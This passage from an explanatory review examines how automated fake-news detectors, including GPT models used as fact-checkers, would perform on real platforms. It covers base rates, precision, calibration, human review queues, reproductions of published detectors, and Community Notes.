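Saju and colleagues tested claims in 30 languages, and GPT-3.5's error rate ranged from 12.5% in Dutch to 49.9% in Serbian, with German at 17.1% and Arabic at 46%. Language may not be the only cause, because fact-checkers in different countries choose different kinds of claims. But *The Perils & Promises* found that first translating claims into English greatly improved the models' results, which suggests that language itself matters. The models were also better at judging claims expressed as opinions than plain statements of fact (79% versus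 65% for GPT-4o). Saju and colleagues suspect that the models respond more to tone and plausibility than to the facts.

Models that search also raise a concern about political balance. DeVerna and colleagues rated the political leaning of the sources the GPT models cited, based on the leanings of the people who share those sources on Twitter. The sources were mostly reliable but leaned left, even with PolitiFact excluded. These ratings cover only the choice of sources, so they do not show whether the verdicts favour one side.

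## What would a reported accuracy mean on a real platform?

Most of the detectors described so far were tested on data in which about half the items were fake. On a platform, real items usually far outnumber fake ones, so a detector with the same error rates raises many more false alarms for every fake it catches.

### Precision depends on the base rate

Bayes' rule shows how large the effect is. Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, which is the share of real items that the detector wrongly flags. Flagged fakes make up r × π of all items, and flagged real items make up f × (1 − π), so:

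precision = r × π / (r × π + f × (1 − π))

Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and clears 95% of real items, so r = 0.95 and f = 0.05. For 100,000 items, the formula gives:

| Share of items that are fake | Fakes caught | Real items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16.1% |
| 0.15% | about 143 | about 4,993 | 2.8% |

The detector is 95% accurate in every row, but at a base rate of 1%, a program that always answered "real" would be 99% accurate.

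Solving the formula for f shows how few false alarms a detector can afford if it is to reach a precision P:

f = r × π × (1 − P) / (P × (1 − π))

To reach 90% precision at a base rate of 1% with the same recall, f must be 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.99) = 0.00107, or about 0.11%. The detector can flag at most about one real item in 940, instead of one in 20.

Most test sets are too small to show that a detector's false alarm rate is 0.11% or lower. Even if the detector raised no false alarms, the test would need about 2,800 real items to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. Hoy's test on Facebook links used 500 real items per round.

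The formula is also accurate only if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same outside the test, and earlier sections showed they often don't. At a base rate of 1%, Verma's linear detector would have a precision of 15% with its error rates on new subjects, compared with 62% with the same recall and the false-alarm rate from the random split.

### How common fake news is

The 0.15% figure comes from Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*. They combined data from large panels of Americans whose television, computer and phone use was recorded between 2016 and 2018. They counted fake news consumption as any time spent on 98 websites that researchers, fact-checkers or journalists had identified as fake, deceptive, low-quality or hyperpartisan. The average adult spent 460 minutes a day on media, and about 41 seconds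 of that (0.15%) on these sites.

Fake news made up a larger share of news consumption, about 1%, than of all media time, because only about 14% of media time went to news. Most of that news was on television, where Allen and colleagues counted no station as fake. People spent 9.7 minutes a day on online news, about 7% of it on fake news sites.

The estimate also depends on how misinformation is defined. The list of sites includes Breitbart, which makes the estimate higher than one limited to fabricated news. But defining misinformation by publisher misses false reports from generally reliable outlets and false posts that don't link to a website. Xiao and Mayer cite a study of 2016 election news in which the share of misinformation ranged from 2% to 40%, depending on which list of unreliable sites the researchers used.

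Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) is the newest measurement. It collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Professional fact-checkers labelled a sample of 500 posts per platform and country, selected with probability proportional to views. False or misleading posts made up 25% of the relevant posts on TikTok, 15% on Facebook, 12% on YouTube, 11% on X, 8% on Instagram and 1% on LinkedIn.

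These figures are so much higher than Allen and colleagues' partly because they cover only posts on health, migration, climate change, the war in Ukraine and national politics. Half of the search terms were ambiguous or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam", and the project discarded posts on irrelevant topics such as sports and entertainment. Also counting abusive posts and posts that support a misleading narrative without an outright falsehood raises the range from 1–25% to 4–43%. About a third of the TikTok posts were unverifiable, for instance because they expressed opinions, and leaving those out would raise TikTok's 25% to about 44%. Most datasets for training detectors have no category for unverifiable posts.

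*Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* (2024) estimates that web searchers who are not looking for a particular unreliable site end up on an unreliable site in 0.3% to 0.4% of cases.

The table applies the same hypothetical detector to these streams.

| Stream | What counts as fake | Share | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US media time, 2016–2018 | Listed publishers | 0.15% | 3% |
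| Web searches not aimed at unreliable sites | Rated publishers | 0.3–0.4% | 5–7% |
| All US news time, 2016–2018 | Listed publishers | 1% | 16% |
| US online news time, 2016–2018 | Listed publishers | 7% | 59% |
| X, five risky topics, 2025 | Checked posts | 11% | 69% |
| TikTok, five risky topics, 2025 | Checked posts | 25% | 86% |

A platform can therefore raise precision by using the detector only on topics where false posts are common. The gain may be smaller than in the table, because real and fake posts about vaccines are probably harder to tell apart than real and fake posts about football.

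A detector with high precision can still miss most of the harm. Jennifer Allen and colleagues studied vaccine-related links on Facebook during the first three months of the US vaccine rollout. According to MIT Sloan's account of the study, vaccine-sceptical content that fact-checkers had not flagged reduced people's intention to get vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged misinformation. Flagged items were more persuasive per view, but few people saw them. More than 50 million people saw a single *Chicago Tribune* article about a doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service, reports that the article had over six times as many views as all the flagged content combined. It was accurate but misleading, so a perfect detector of false statements would not have flagged it.

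### Calibration and the cost of errors

A detector is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequencies, so that 80% of the items with a score of 0.8 are fake. A detector calibrated on a balanced dataset will be badly calibrated on a platform. If only the base rate has changed, the scores can be corrected with the odds, p / (1 − p):

odds on the platform = s / (1 − s) × π / (1 − π)

On a balanced dataset, a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that an item is fake. If only 1% of the items on a platform are fake, the odds fall to 19 × 1/99 = 0.19, which is a probability of 16%. For an item to have a 90% probability of being fake, its original score must be at least 0.9989. Such a threshold is hard to set reliably, because few validation sets have enough items with scores that high. Correcting for the base rate also fails if the items have changed, as in the ISOT audit, where a threshold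 chosen on political news was too low for world news.

Where the threshold should be depends on what each kind of error costs. Let A be the cost of suppressing a true item and B the cost of letting a false one through. If an item is fake with probability p, suppressing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A and leaving it up has an expected cost of p × B. Suppressing it is therefore the better choice only if

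p > A / (A + B)

If suppressing a true report is nine times as bad as passing a false one, the threshold for suppressing a report is a 0.9 probability that it is false. Accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad, which implies a threshold of 0.5.

In the example with 100,000 items and a base rate of 1%, removing every flagged item would take down 950 fakes and 4,950 real items. That would be worthwhile only if letting a fake through were more than five times as bad as removing a real item. The harm from a mistake also varies from item to item, since a false post with a million views probably does more damage than one with ten.

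### Ranking posts for human checkers

If a flag only sends a post to a person for review, a false alarm wastes a few minutes of that person's time. If missing a fake is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary review, the threshold for flagging a post falls to about a 2% chance that it is fake. Low precision is then acceptable, provided the review queue contains a much higher share of fakes than a random sample would.

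If a team can check 200 posts a day and 1% of posts are fake, a random 200 would contain about two fakes, while a random 200 of the posts the detector flags would contain about 32. Checking the highest-scoring posts first should find more fakes, and weighting the scores by expected views would put the most harmful posts first. For this use, the number of fakes among the top 200 posts is a better measure than accuracy.

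Xiao and Mayer report that online platforms and commercial fact-checking services already combine people and software in this way, for example by using software to find copies of posts that people have flagged. They recommend that researchers treat detection as the problem of choosing which cases human moderators should review first. *The Limits of Machine Learning Models of Misinformation* (2025) argues that such models are at most a kind of recommender system, not truth detectors.

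If checkers review only the posts that the detector ranks highly, a new version trained on their verdicts never learns from the fakes that the old one missed. Checking a random sample of unflagged posts would help, and would also provide an estimate of recall. But in the example, 50 missed fakes are spread among 94,100 unflagged posts, so checkers would have to read about 1,900 posts on average to find one.

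### What happened when researchers reran published detectors

Xiao and Mayer reviewed how well published detectors suit platforms' needs. The final edition, published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, covers 248 papers from 2009 to 2024 and examines the methods of 87 in depth. They selected papers mainly by citations, so the review leans towards established methods, and they left a detailed discussion of large language models to future work.

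They found the following problems in the design of the studies:

- **Indirect targets.** Every detector of fake articles in the review relied on an indirect sign of falsehood, such as writing style or topic, instead of checking facts.
- **Old data.** Of the papers on articles, 44% used public datasets released years before the research began.
- **Familiar topics.** In 42% of the papers on articles, the training and test texts covered the same topic, such as the 2016 election.
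- **Mismatched dates.** One study of websites combined text from 2016 and 2017 with technical data about the same sites from around 2019.
- **Few realistic tests.** Fewer than 10% of all methods were tested on current data, and fewer than 5% in real time.

Only one paper on articles tested its detector on writers who were trying to evade it, and accuracy fell from over 80% to about 50%.

Xiao and Mayer got both code and data in fewer than 30% of their attempts. In one search covering 50 papers, they found complete methods or data for 14 on their own. They contacted 27 authors about the others. Nine replied, and six provided code or partial data.

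They then reran three detectors. For each type of detector, they started with the most cited paper and moved down the list until they found one whose materials they could obtain, so the three are not a random sample.

The first was a neural network by Nasir and colleagues that classifies articles. When Xiao and Mayer reproduced its results, it reached 99.5% accuracy on ISOT but only 52.1% on FA-KES, slightly below the 53% from always answering "real". They also tested it on 100 genuine Reuters articles and 100 genuine *New York Times* articles from May 2023, where its accuracy was 72.7% and 67.3%. On the half-falsified versions of these collections, mentioned in the first section, its accuracy was 50.7% and 49.2%.

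If these figures are right, the detector wrongly flagged at least 27% of genuine articles. Even if it caught every fake, its precision would be under 4% on a platform where 1% of articles are fake. But the printed results contradict each other. The detector supposedly labelled every unaltered article in the half-falsified Reuters collection as fake. Those articles are also half of the original collection, so its accuracy on the original could not have been above 50%, yet the reported figure is 72.7%. The results on the falsified collections are more believable, since a detector that judges style should do no better than guessing on them.

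The second detector, TrollMagnifier, looks for Reddit accounts that behave like known Russian trolls. Its creators supplied the data and code, and Xiao and Mayer reproduced the published results. Only one of its six features, the number of comments on posts where trolls had also commented, consistently gave an accuracy above 60% by itself. Most of the others were no better than guessing. Because the data had no account names, Xiao and Mayer could not check whether the accounts the detector identified looked like trolls.

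The third, by Baly and colleagues, rates the reliability and political bias of 1,066 news websites from their articles, Wikipedia pages, social media accounts, web addresses and traffic. Xiao and Mayer reproduced its results too. In 11 of 12 tests, using only the articles and Wikipedia pages worked about as well as using all the features, so the system was in effect a text classifier. They could not test it on current websites because the feature-extraction code was missing.

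All three papers could be reproduced on their original data, but only the article detector could be tested on new data. It did no better than guessing when some of the new articles were false. Xiao and Mayer conclude that fully automated detection has limited ability to find misinformation written by people. Three detectors are weak evidence for a conclusion about the whole field, but this one is consistent with larger cross-dataset tests by other teams.

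### How people compare

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 publications in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the ratings followed a normal distribution, this would correspond to an AUC of roughly 0.79, but the conversion is loose because the studies used different rating scales. In the studies with individual-level data, about 80% of participants rated true news as more accurate than false news on average.

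Participants were also slightly better, by 0.32 standard deviations, at recognising false news as false than true news as true. On a real platform, this scepticism produces many false alarms. Pfänder and Altay give the example of a hypothetical group that believes 50% of true news and 20% of false news. If not believing an item counts as flagging it, the group has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, so its precision would be 1.6% if 1% of items were false. Pfänder and Altay argue that rejecting true news may distort people's beliefs more than accepting false news does, because true news is much more common.

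The tests on people share some weaknesses with the tests on detectors. Most of the false items came from fact-checking sites. Three papers instead collected headlines from news outlets as they appeared and had people and fact-checkers rate them soon afterwards. Participants in these studies were worse at telling true from false and tended to believe too much rather than too little. Being asked about accuracy may also make people more careful than they are when they scroll through a feed.

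Individuals are therefore not a very high standard for a detector to beat. Groups do better, and Pfänder and Altay cite research in which the combined ratings of small groups were as good as those of professional fact-checkers. This supports crowdsourced fact-checking, which some platforms have adopted.

### What platforms use and where new labels come from

Platforms publish little about how accurate their detectors are. Facebook and Twitter announced in 2017 that they would use automated tools to find possible rumours for fact-checkers. In the 2023 edition of their review, Xiao and Mayer quote leaked Facebook documents from the COVID-19 pandemic that described the company's ability to detect vaccine-hesitant comments as "bad in English" and "basically non-existent elsewhere". This is direct evidence about a deployed system, but it includes no precision or recall figures.

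Other evidence from real use is also incomplete. In two studies in the review, detectors of unreliable websites performed much worse in real-time tests than in experiments, probably because most websites contain no news. Zhu and colleagues could not publish ENDEF's scores on data from a working Chinese system, but about 2.4% of the items there were fake. At that base rate, the hypothetical 95% detector would have a precision of 32%.

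Xiao and Mayer found that platforms still rely mainly on user reports and human moderators. In 2023, Twitter's former head of trust and safety said that no automated solution worked across different kinds of misinformation. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes like those on X, which appear only if people with different political views rate them as helpful.

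In September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. Bell (2026) reports in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* that the company has suggested its work with fact-checkers could end. Meta's Oversight Board, which advises the company on content rules, asked it to keep professional fact-checking alongside the notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

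This matters for detectors because fact-checkers' verdicts are the main source of item-level labels. Community Notes could replace some of them, but they cover a different and probably smaller set of posts. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates that after a year and a half, Meta's 1.4 million contributors had produced an average of only 0.036 published notes each. On X, about 10% of the notes users write are published. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

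A missing note is therefore weak evidence that a post is true. If researchers treated every post without a note as real, they would mislabel 97% of the false posts in Mantzarlis's comparison. The posts with notes would also be an unusual selection, because a note appears only if contributors who disagree politically agree that it is helpful. Notes on the most divisive claims may be the least likely to appear, so a detector trained on notes would have few examples of such claims.

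Platforms that sign the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation commit to working with fact-checkers and giving researchers access to data. Since July 2025, the code has been a benchmark for compliance with the Digital Services Act. Yet when Science Feedback asked all six platforms for a random sample of posts, only LinkedIn supplied one. TikTok and YouTube gave access through their programming interfaces, and for the other three the project had to use search functions and outside tools. Without random samples, outside researchers can only approximate how common fake news is on a platform, and so how many of a detector's flags would be false alarms.
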